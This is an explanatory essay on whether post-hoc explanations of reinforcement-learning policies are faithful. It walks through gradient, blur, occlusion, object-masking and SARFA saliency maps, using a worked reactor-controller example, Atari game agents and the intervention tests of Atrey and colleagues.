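# Unfaithful Post-Hoc Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Policies

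## Reinforcement-learning controllers, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that score better. Some industrial plants now run on controllers trained this way, while a human operator watches. The operator must sometimes decide on a takeover, which means switching off the controller and running the process by hand. For example, a temperature may be climbing when the controller closes a valve that the operator would have opened. Beside the action, the screen shows a bar chart that attributes most of the decision to one pressure sensor. If the chart is right, the operator knows which instrument to check, but a wrong chart may lead the operator to find that sensor in good order and leave a bad controller running, or to switch off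 a good one.

A separate method computed that chart after the controller had chosen its action, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the chart matches how the controller chose it. Researchers who have tested such methods have often found that the explanations don't match the controller's actual computation.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses an amine solution to remove acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from raw natural gas, then regenerates the amine with steam. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the learned control system, reported that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents now control this step directly. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions could still be used. Initial results were 10 to 15 per cent less amine and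 steam use, about 5 per cent less power use, and far less manual intervention by operators. However, operators who seldom use the controls get little practice for when they need to intervene, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. AI control is also becoming a standard feature of plant equipment. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a new release of the company's control system that supports it, on sale since 19 November 2026.

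### Policies, returns and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task, such as running a plant or playing a game, as a sequence of steps. At each step the task is in some state s, the controller takes an action a, the state changes (partly by chance), and the controller receives a numerical reward R(s, a). The policy, written π, is the rule the controller uses to turn observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network. Some policies have one fixed action for each situation, while others assign probabilities to actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A real controller rarely observes the whole state, since it relies on sensor readings that can be the same for two different states of the plant.

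Designers have to specify the reward, and in a plant they mostly base it on money and operating limits. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defined the reward as the negative of the sum of the energy cost, a penalty for excess pressure and a penalty for switching compressors too often. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later ones counting for less. A reward t steps ahead gets the weight γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, so a good policy may spend money on extra cooling now to avoid a larger loss much later. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

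Three further quantities describe how good a situation or an action is. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The state value V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s if policy π chooses every action from there on. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect if the next action is a and π chooses all the later ones. The advantage is the difference between them:

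$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Suppose that in some state a policy opens a valve with probability 0.8 and leaves it alone with probability 0.2. The expected returns are 10 for opening it and 5 for leaving it alone, so the state value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Opening the valve then has an advantage of +1, and leaving it alone has an advantage of −4. If both returns were 100 points higher, the state value would be 109 but the advantages would be the same. An operator can therefore use the state value to judge how well things are going, but not to judge which action is better.

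The superscript π indicates that a state value is defined for a particular policy. The value a controller has learned for the present state is therefore conditional on the controller staying in charge. After a takeover, the outcome depends on the operator's habits and skill. An operator deciding whether to take over has to compare the controller's expected return with their own, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of the controller's return is only half of what they need.

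### What post-hoc explanations look like

Knowing all these definitions does not help anyone read a neural network, whose policy consists of a great many learned weights with no labels on them. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained policy's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with intrinsic explanation, where the policy itself has a readable form such as a short list of rules or an equation. The main post-hoc kinds are these:

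- A saliency map is a heatmap over an input image that marks the regions which, according to the method, matter for the policy's output.
- An attribution gives each input, such as a sensor reading, a number for its share in an output.
- A counterfactual example is an altered input on which the policy would have acted differently ("with the pressure half a bar lower, the valve would have stayed shut").
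- A behaviour summary is a selection of situations or short sequences that gives an overview of what the policy tends to do.
- A written reason is a sentence or two of ordinary language about why the policy acted as it did, usually from a text generator.

Some methods explain a policy using a surrogate, a more readable model that learns to imitate it. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, lists 34 works of this type. Half of them use decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs.

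### Three questions an explanation may answer

Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain one action, a sequence of steps, or the whole policy. We can also sort them by the question they answer, using the quantities defined above. One question is why the controller took a particular action, which concerns π(a|s) in the current state. Another is what return to expect from the current state, which is the state value. A third is what makes the policy perform well, meaning which inputs or moments its average return over whole runs depends on.

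An input's effects on the state value, the chosen action and the controller's performance can differ, even in ordinary situations. For example, if a gauge shows that a feed tank is running empty and production must stop within the hour whatever the controller does, the reading greatly lowers the state value but may have no bearing on how far to open a coolant valve. Another controller might use a motor's temperature to choose between two identical pumps. The temperature determines the action, but the controller would perform just as well without that reading because either pump would do.

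What an explanation method explains depends on which of the controller's outputs it analyses. A Deep Q-Network estimates the value of each action, meaning its expected return, and the controller takes the action with the highest value. The same numbers therefore give both the expected returns and the choice, although only the differences between them determine the choice. Other designs learn a policy and a value function side by side, and the policy alone picks the actions. In these designs, a heatmap of the value output may accurately show what influences the predicted return, but it does not show why the controller chose an action.

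Researchers have built separate tools for the question about performance. Cheng and colleagues describe StateMask, which trains a second network to pick time steps at which the agent can act at random while reducing the final reward as little as possible. The steps where the agent cannot do this are the critical ones. Other methods use recorded runs to estimate each step's contribution to the final reward. Cheng and colleagues note that these estimates depend on the quality of the recordings, so they are of limited use for states that the recordings lack.

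The same survey describes a common way to score explanations in this field. The researcher removes whatever the explanation marked as critical and measures how far the agent's performance falls. The result is usually called a fidelity score, which is slightly misleading because it measures only how much the removed information matters to performance. In the example with the two pumps, removing the motor temperature changes the agent's actions but doesn't reduce its reward, so an explanation that correctly named that temperature as the reason for the choice would score poorly.

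### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what drives the policy's behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two strictly apart. They wrote about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies to other systems too. Their clearest example is written explanations. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce text that resembles good human explanations. This training encourages plausibility, but it doesn't tie the text to the computation that the generator is supposed to explain.

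They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the program reached its result. An obviously bad explanation would at least have put the judge on guard. The operator with the bar chart is in much the same position but has less time.

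Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to judge it or by measuring whether it improves their work. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Their example against the second test is a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model in the right cases and score better at their task, even though the highlights don't show which words the model used.

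This is an extreme case, and a deliberately silly one. It does establish that usefulness and faithfulness need separate measurements. (In fairness to the invented system, an operator might be glad to have it, since a reliable signal of when the controller is wrong is worth a lot. It would just be a warning light, and somebody should label it as one.)

### Can a post-hoc explanation be wholly faithful?

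In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of a black-box model cannot be completely faithful to it. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that should reproduce most of what the original model does. If the explanation were completely faithful, it would compute the same thing as the original and could replace it, which would mean the original was understandable all along. So if a model is too complicated to understand, any understandable explanation of it must depart from it somewhere.

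Rudin then argues that users cannot trust a model on the basis of a partly correct explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and users do not know which cases it gets wrong, so they cannot trust it in any given case.

The argument holds for surrogates, which Rudin's definition describes, but it fits some other kinds of explanation less well. For example, a statement that a controller does not use the outdoor temperature can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the controller. Rudin criticizes incomplete explanations separately, using the example of a dog picture for which the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the heatmap of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the picture the network uses, but neither shows how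 it uses them.

Rudin's most damaging point, though, is that even an explanation that nearly always matches a model's output may reach it for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race correlates with both in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond these correlations, but she cannot say more because the formula is a trade secret.

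Much of the work on testing explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in a review of the tests then in use, along with two others. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. The third, which heatmaps require, is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and the COMPAS case, if Rudin reads it correctly, is a direct counterexample to the first.

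Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that strict faithfulness is unattainable, and they call it a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation is an approximation, shorter than the process it describes, so the two must diverge on some inputs. Unlike Rudin, they conclude that if every method fails somewhere, another paper with a counterexample teaches very little. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. An engineer who wants to know whether a controller uses a certain sensor at all needs much less faithfulness than an operator who wants to know why a valve has just closed in a state that nobody on the shift has seen before.

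This is a sensible reply, but it does not solve the 90 per cent problem. A user who knows how faithful explanations are on average still does not know whether the one on the screen is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that it would help to know the degree of faithfulness for that type of case, but they left it to later research to work out how to measure it. The disagreement with Rudin is therefore largely about whether tests can detect where an explanation is wrong before someone relies on it.

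Rudin advises building readable models where the stakes are high instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The supporting evidence comes mainly from prediction on structured data. In a project to forecast failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1 per cent in performance, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data. This evidence does not settle whether the same holds for controllers that have to plan ahead. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. For some years researchers treated attention weights, the numbers by which many networks weight the parts of their input, as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on whether those weights were faithful.

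### A reactor with two controllers

These issues are easier to follow in a system small enough to write out in full. In this example, coolant flows through a jacket around a chemical reactor that produces heat. The two readings are the reactor temperature, x1, and the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the jacket, x2. Both are deviations from their usual values in standard units, so x1 = 1 means the reactor is warmer than usual by one typical fluctuation. The action u is how far the coolant valve moves from its usual position, and a positive u opens it further.

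Controller A uses the rule u = 2·x1, and controller B uses u = 5·x1 − 3·x2. Neither is a neural network, and anyone can see from the rules exactly how each controller uses the readings x1 and x2.

In normal operation the jacket warms and cools with the reactor, so x1 = x2. (This is an idealisation, since in a real reactor the jacket would lag a little and both sensors would be noisy.) When both readings equal x, B's rule becomes 5x − 3x = 2x, which is A's rule, so the two controllers move the valve identically. The readings can also differ, for example when the reactor is one unit too warm but the jacket outlet stays at its usual temperature.

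| Situation | x1 | x2 | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, warm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal operation, cool | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Reactor warm, jacket outlet as usual | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, controller A opens the valve by 2 and controller B opens it by 5.

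## How a saliency map of an agent is computed and what it leaves out

To compute a saliency map, a researcher changes part of the agent's input image, or calculates what a tiny change would do, and records how much the agent's output changes. The parts with the largest effect get the brightest colours. Methods differ in how they change the image, which output they measure, and how they turn the result into one number per region.

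Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent receives the screen as an image and chooses a joystick action. In Pong it moves a paddle to return a ball to an opponent, and in Breakout it bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall.

### Gradient maps

A gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how steeply the output changes with one input. Controller A's slopes are 2 for the reactor temperature x1 and 0 for the jacket temperature x2, and controller B's are 5 and −3. Both rules are linear, so the slopes are the same in every situation and describe the controllers completely.

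Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to neural networks that classify pictures. A network's output f is far from linear, but near a particular image I₀ a linear approximation works:

$$f(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows the size of w at each pixel but not its sign. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives all the slopes. Simonyan and colleagues used it to locate objects in pictures with a network trained only on labels for whole pictures. Their entry in a localisation contest had an error of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose training included the objects' positions.

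With an agent, the researcher must also decide which output to differentiate. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network with one branch for the state value and another for the advantages, and drew a separate map for each. In the racing game Enduro, the state value depended mostly on the road near the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantages depended strongly on the image only when a car was directly ahead, which is when steering matters. The maps were meant to illustrate what each branch had learned, and they do that well, although the published example has only two frames.

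A gradient map shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to when the image changes slightly. It does not cover larger changes. Suppose controller A's valve can open by at most 3. At x1 = 2 the rule gives 4, so the valve is at its limit and a slightly higher or lower temperature makes no difference. The slope is 0, even though the valve is fully open only because the temperature is high.

### Blurring or covering part of a frame

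Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents generally poor. They argued that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, which lead away from any realistic image. Their own method blurs one small region at a time. For a location (i, j) on the screen, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M,$$

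where A(I) is a blurred copy of the frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. They then run the agent on both versions and compute

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2.$$

In other words, they square the change in the output for each action, add up the squares and halve the sum. π(I) stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities in its last step. They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 frame, and interpolate to fill in the rest. Their agents also estimate the state value, so they apply the same formula to that estimate to get a second map, which they print in another colour.

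They chose blurring because it removes information while adding little. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas a grey square would hide the ball but also add new edges and a new colour. They remark that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. They intended the map to identify the key information in a frame that the policy uses to select its action, but the formula measures only how much blurring a region of the current frame changes the logits. They also checked whether the map helped students judge agents.

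They used logits instead of probabilities because the maps came out sharper. This kind of reason is common in the field but isn't very good, because sharpness makes a map more plausible without being evidence that it is faithful. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody has an independent account of what such a network computes, so a map can look convincing and be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

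Occlusion is older and simpler. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced it for image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they covered portions of a picture to learn which ones mattered for the classification. For agents, Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, slide a square of uniform colour across the frame and in effect compute

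$$S = q(I) - q(I'),$$

where q is the estimated value of the action that the agent chose on the original frame. A positive score means that the agent values this action less once the square is covered. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works even when nobody can look inside the network. It says nothing about the other actions, because their values are not in the formula.

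### Masking whole objects

Gradient and patch methods both compute saliency without using the boundaries of objects on the screen. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) objected in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a pixel saliency map of the maze game Ms. Pac-Man shows only a vague bright area. A viewer can tell roughly which part of the maze matters, but not which object matters or why the agent turns right.

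Their alternative first finds the objects by comparing the screen with small template pictures of each kind. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and computes

$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_o, a),$$

where s is the original screen, s_o is the screen without the object, and a is the chosen action. This is the occlusion formula with an object in place of a square. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, interpret the sign as well. If w is positive, the expected return falls without the object, so they call the object "good". If w is negative, they call it "bad".

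These labels are reasonable as descriptions of the agent's forecast, since a ghost that lowers the expected return is bad in that sense. But a ghost can lower the expected return of going left and going right equally, and then it doesn't explain why the agent went right. The method also covers only objects for which someone has supplied a template, and the agent may use other features of the screen.

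### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed to keep such features out of the map. Its main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing white, makes a bishop move that traps black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes white's prospects much worse whatever move white plays, so both the blur formula and object masking mark it as important. The blur formula also marks a black pawn whose removal improves another of white's moves but doesn't change the value of the chosen one.

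They called their method SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and measures how much of its share the chosen action â loses when the feature is removed:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

If every action loses the same amount of value, the shares stay as they were and Δp is zero. This takes care of the white queen. For the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and compares these shares before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures the difference. It is 0 if the two sets of shares are the same and grows as they move apart. The final score is

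$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low. (The appendix of Huber and colleagues gives K as the divergence itself. That would reverse its effect, since a feature would then score higher for disturbing the other actions.)

Suppose three actions have the values 4, 1 and 1, and the agent takes the first. If removing a feature lowers the first value to 2, then Δp is 0.33, K is 1 and the score is 0.50. If removing another feature instead raises the second value from 1 to 3, the first action is still the best and its value is unchanged. This is the pawn's situation, and the score ought to be close to zero. But Δp is 0.20, K is 0.75 and the score is 0.32, nearly two thirds of the first feature's score. Without the correction by K, the score would have been 0.34, so the correction lowers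 it by only 0.02. The correction can lower the score more in chess, where a position offers dozens of moves and the divergence can be larger.

The pawn may also be relevant after all. If it makes an alternative move unattractive, it may be part of why the program did not choose that move. Puri and colleagues judged relevance by the tactic that a chess player sees in the position, and they tested how useful the maps were to chess players. Neither method shows what Stockfish computed. SARFA scores show only that removing a feature reduces the chosen action's lead over the alternatives, on a scale that depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the scores without changing which policy is best.

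### Images that never occur in the game

Four of these five methods run the agent on an altered image, which may be unlike anything it was trained on. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise this objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, noting that a game draws each frame from an internal state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Blurring a patch changes the frame but not the state, so the result is usually an image that no state of the game would produce. The network still outputs numbers for that image, but training never corrected them.

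In the reactor example, suppose two networks learn to control the valve only from records of normal operation, in which x1 always equals x2. One learns controller A's rule and the other learns B's. Both rules fit the records equally well, so chance determines which one a network learns. In the warm state, both readings are 1. If x2 is then masked by setting it to 0, the first network still opens the valve by 2, but the second opens it by 5. A map would mark x2 as irrelevant for the first network and important for the second, although both run the plant in exactly the same way.

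The map is correct about both networks in this case, and an engineer who worries that the jacket sensor might fail and read 0 would want the information it gives. But it would be wrong to conclude from the map that the two networks respond differently to the plant in normal operation.

A further problem with images is that a patch may mean something to the agent. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch tends to erase whatever it covers. In Breakout, a black square on the wall looks much like a gap in the bricks, while a grey square in the same place may resemble nothing the agent has seen. Blurring was supposed to reduce this dependence on the choice of patch, but Huber and colleagues concluded from their comparison that every such map, including those made by blurring, shows only how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of change.

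Masking whole objects works better when the result is a screen the game could produce, such as Ms. Pac-Man's maze with one fewer pellet. Removing a chess piece also works fairly well, because it usually leaves a legal position. But Puri and colleagues had to stop their program from removing the king, and they acknowledge that SARFA could remove the paddle from Pong.

Newer methods have the same problem, because they still need something to put in place of the hidden pixels. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes a second network that learns to draw a mask for each action, which replaces the patch-by-patch search. The options it lists for the hidden pixels are setting them to zero or a constant, blurring them, or cropping them.

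Gradient maps use the original frame without actually altering it. But each gradient value describes the effect of slightly changing one pixel while all the others stay fixed, which rarely happens in a game.

### Expected return mixed with preference

The white queen is an example of a general problem with action values, which is that a change in the situation moves all of them together. Suppose an agent has two actions with values 10 and 9, so it takes the first. The table shows three ways masking a patch might change these values, and the scores the formulas give in each case.

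| Values after masking | Preferred action | Blur formula | Occlusion or object masking | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | first | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | second | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 and 12 | second | 4.5 | 0 | 0.76 |

In the first row both values fall by 4. The blur formula gives ½(4² + 4²) = 16, the highest score in its column, but the first action still leads by 1, so the agent acts as it did before. SARFA gives 0 because the shares have not changed. In the second row the patch reverses the decision, but the blur formula gives only 1, so anyone using that map to find the reason for the action would look in the wrong place.

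The last row shows a different failure. Masking the patch leaves the first action's value at 10 but raises the second's to 12, so the agent switches to the second action. Occlusion and object masking give the patch a score of 0, since they measure only the change in value of the action the agent originally chose.

These numbers are invented, but the imbalance between the two components can be much greater in practice. Wang and colleagues reported that, for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the best action's value exceeded the second-best's by only about 0.04 on average. Suppose two actions have values of 15.04 and 15.00. If removing a patch swaps these values and so changes the decision, the patch gets a blur score of 0.0016. If removing a second patch lowers both values by 1 and leaves the decision unchanged, that patch gets a score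 of 1, which is 625 times as high. On a heatmap with ordinary colour scaling, the first patch would be invisible even though it decides the action. SARFA gives the two patches scores of about 0.04 and 0, which at least puts them in the right order.

Greydanus and colleagues applied their formula to logits rather than action values, and their agents have a separate output for the state value. Their policy map can still have this problem, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the action probabilities unchanged. If the 10 and 9 are logits that fall to 6 and 5, the score is again 16 and the policy is unchanged. With probabilities in the formula, the score would have been 0. Using logits made the maps sharper, but it also made them sensitive to changes that cannot affect the agent's behaviour.

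A game's score display is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but it seldom helps anyone choose the next move. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the score, while the other methods they tried regularly did. Highlighting it isn't an error if the map is meant to explain the agent's expected return rather than its choice of move.

### One frame and one feature at a time

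Unlike an image classifier, an agent chooses a sequence of actions, and an action may make sense only because of something that happens much later. Suppose a plant controller runs extra cooling now, at added expense, to avoid a loss in an hour. A saliency map of the current readings can show that the reactor temperature affected the decision, but it can't show the later loss, which isn't one of the readings. A map of the state value can likewise show which regions change the expected return, but not which future rewards make up that return or when they will arrive.

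The map also leaves out information from earlier frames. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues have a memory, but the method blurs only the latest frame and leaves earlier ones unchanged. In one Pong sequence, with the ball approaching, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explained that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little information about it from each new frame. That may well be right, so a dark region on the map does not show that the agent ignores what is there, since the agent may already have the information from earlier frames.

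"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" makes a first attempt to measure the role of memory by shrinking the agent's memory values by 1 per cent and recording the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle. However, the paper acknowledges that the policy may simply be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Masking features one at a time can mislead even within a single frame. A third reactor controller opens the valve by twice the higher of the two temperatures, so when both readings are 1, it opens the valve by 2. If either reading is masked with a 0, the other is still 1 and the valve still opens by 2. Both readings therefore score zero, even though they alone determine the action. Puri and colleagues list this failure to account for combinations among SARFA's limitations, and add that SARFA can't credit something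 for being absent. For example, a chess move may depend on a line of squares being empty, but those squares have no piece to remove.

Collecting maps over many frames helps with some of this. Saulières describes many map methods. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) write that most studies apply such methods to a few frames from one trained agent and then interpret the pictures by eye. They consider this prone to storytelling after the fact. They instead add up the scores of all the pixels that belong to an object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames, and follow the averages through training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network's weights. This gives a much steadier picture than a single heatmap, but Beylier and colleagues say the averages cannot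 establish on their own whether the policy uses an object, and they combine them with tests of the agent's behaviour.

Claims about an agent's strategy go further beyond the saliency maps than any other kind. Good Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the value map light up at the far left of the wall shortly before an agent dug there, and stay lit for about 70 frames. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, it should respond similarly to a tunnel on the right. Maps from games with the tunnel on the left cannot show whether it would, however many there are.

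## Testing an explanation by changing the situation

A researcher can move the tunnel in Breakout to check whether an agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues surveyed what other researchers had concluded from saliency maps, then ran this test and two similar ones.

### Forty-six claims about agents

The survey covered 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of them used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Every claim was based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the bright regions of the map. Forty of the claims (87 per cent) also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 (7 per cent) came with any further experiment.

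Those three experiments were simple, which makes it hard to excuse leaving the other 43 claims untested. One team suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned the meaning of its submarine's oxygen gauge, so they ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Another team suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They added one pellet beside the route, and the agent went straight past it. The same team turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them.

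Atrey and colleagues considered some of the claims impossible to refute, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This is a little harsh, since a researcher could put an enemy in the diver's place and check whether the agent acts the same way. But whoever made the claim would first have to say that by "misunderstood" they meant the agent acts toward the diver as it would toward an enemy.

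To force people to say what they mean, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form of words:

$$\text{concept set } X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned representation } R, \text{ resulting in behaviour } B.$$

For the tunnel, the explanation is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Anyone can observe the paddle movement. The claim about what the agent has learned is more useful because "a partly complete tunnel" includes tunnels in places where the agent has never dug one, so the claim can be used to make predictions about them.

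### Changing the state instead of the picture

The paper sorts changes to a game into three classes, according to what they alter:

- A distortion alters the pixels and nothing else. Blurring a patch is an example.
- A semantics-preserving intervention alters the state of the game, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept that the claim is about. In a mirror image of a Breakout screen, a tunnel is still a tunnel.
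- A fat-hand intervention alters the state but also changes other things that matter to the claim. Moving the player to a new position, for example, changes its distance from everything else.

The class depends on the claim. Mirroring the screen preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel on the left".

State interventions need a game whose state a researcher can edit. The source code of the original Atari games isn't available, so *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reimplements three of them: Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms. Pac-Man. A researcher can pause one of these games at any frame, export and edit its state, and resume play. The game then draws a picture that matches the edited state.

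### The tunnel

Atrey and colleagues took a Breakout frame in which the tunnel was highly salient and shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the salient region should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. They mirrored the brick pattern too, with and without the ball and paddle. The saliency pattern around the tunnel was different in the mirrored frames, so the saliency depended on where the tunnel was.

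This test compares maps with other maps and does not check where the agent sends the ball. Tosch and colleagues had already checked that with another Breakout agent. For each brick in turn, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and counted the steps until the agent hit the remaining brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish all of them quickly, or at least do equally well on both sides. This agent finished a central column very quickly, but was slower on the column to its left and on some bricks at the upper left. All the other bricks took longer still, and roughly the same time each. When they watched the agent play, they saw it hit the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

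### The score and the enemies

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points the first time it covers each line segment, and must avoid five enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its progress along its usual route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by altering the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and followed the first 1,000 steps.

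The agent's accumulated reward changed under all four alterations, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but in its table three of the four are significant, with p-values far below 0.05. They are still weak, since even 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from the scoring, which set saliency to zero once the agent had died.

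Atrey and colleagues correctly concluded that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, but their experiment supports the maps more than that conclusion suggests. A bright score display means that the network's output depends on the score, and the agent did play differently when the score was wrong. However, nobody could tell from the brightness which alterations would do the most harm.

The third test concerned enemies, which seemed more salient when they were near the player. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved salient enemies nearer and farther away. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency for two kinds of saliency map. A negative correlation means that enemies tended to be more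 salient when closer, and an asterisk marks p ≤ 0.01.

| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blurring, normal play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

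The paper's claim that there is clearly no correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness is too strong. With object masking, enemy 4 was brighter when near and enemy 3 when far, and both correlations are statistically significant. (The −0.298 for enemy 2 is almost certainly a misprint for −0.030, because the printed p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030 but is impossible for −0.298 over 1,000 frames.) With blurring, all five enemies were brighter when near. The correlations are weak, and successive frames of a game are so alike that the p-values overstate the evidence. Still, people who thought near enemies looked brighter were right, at least about the blur maps.

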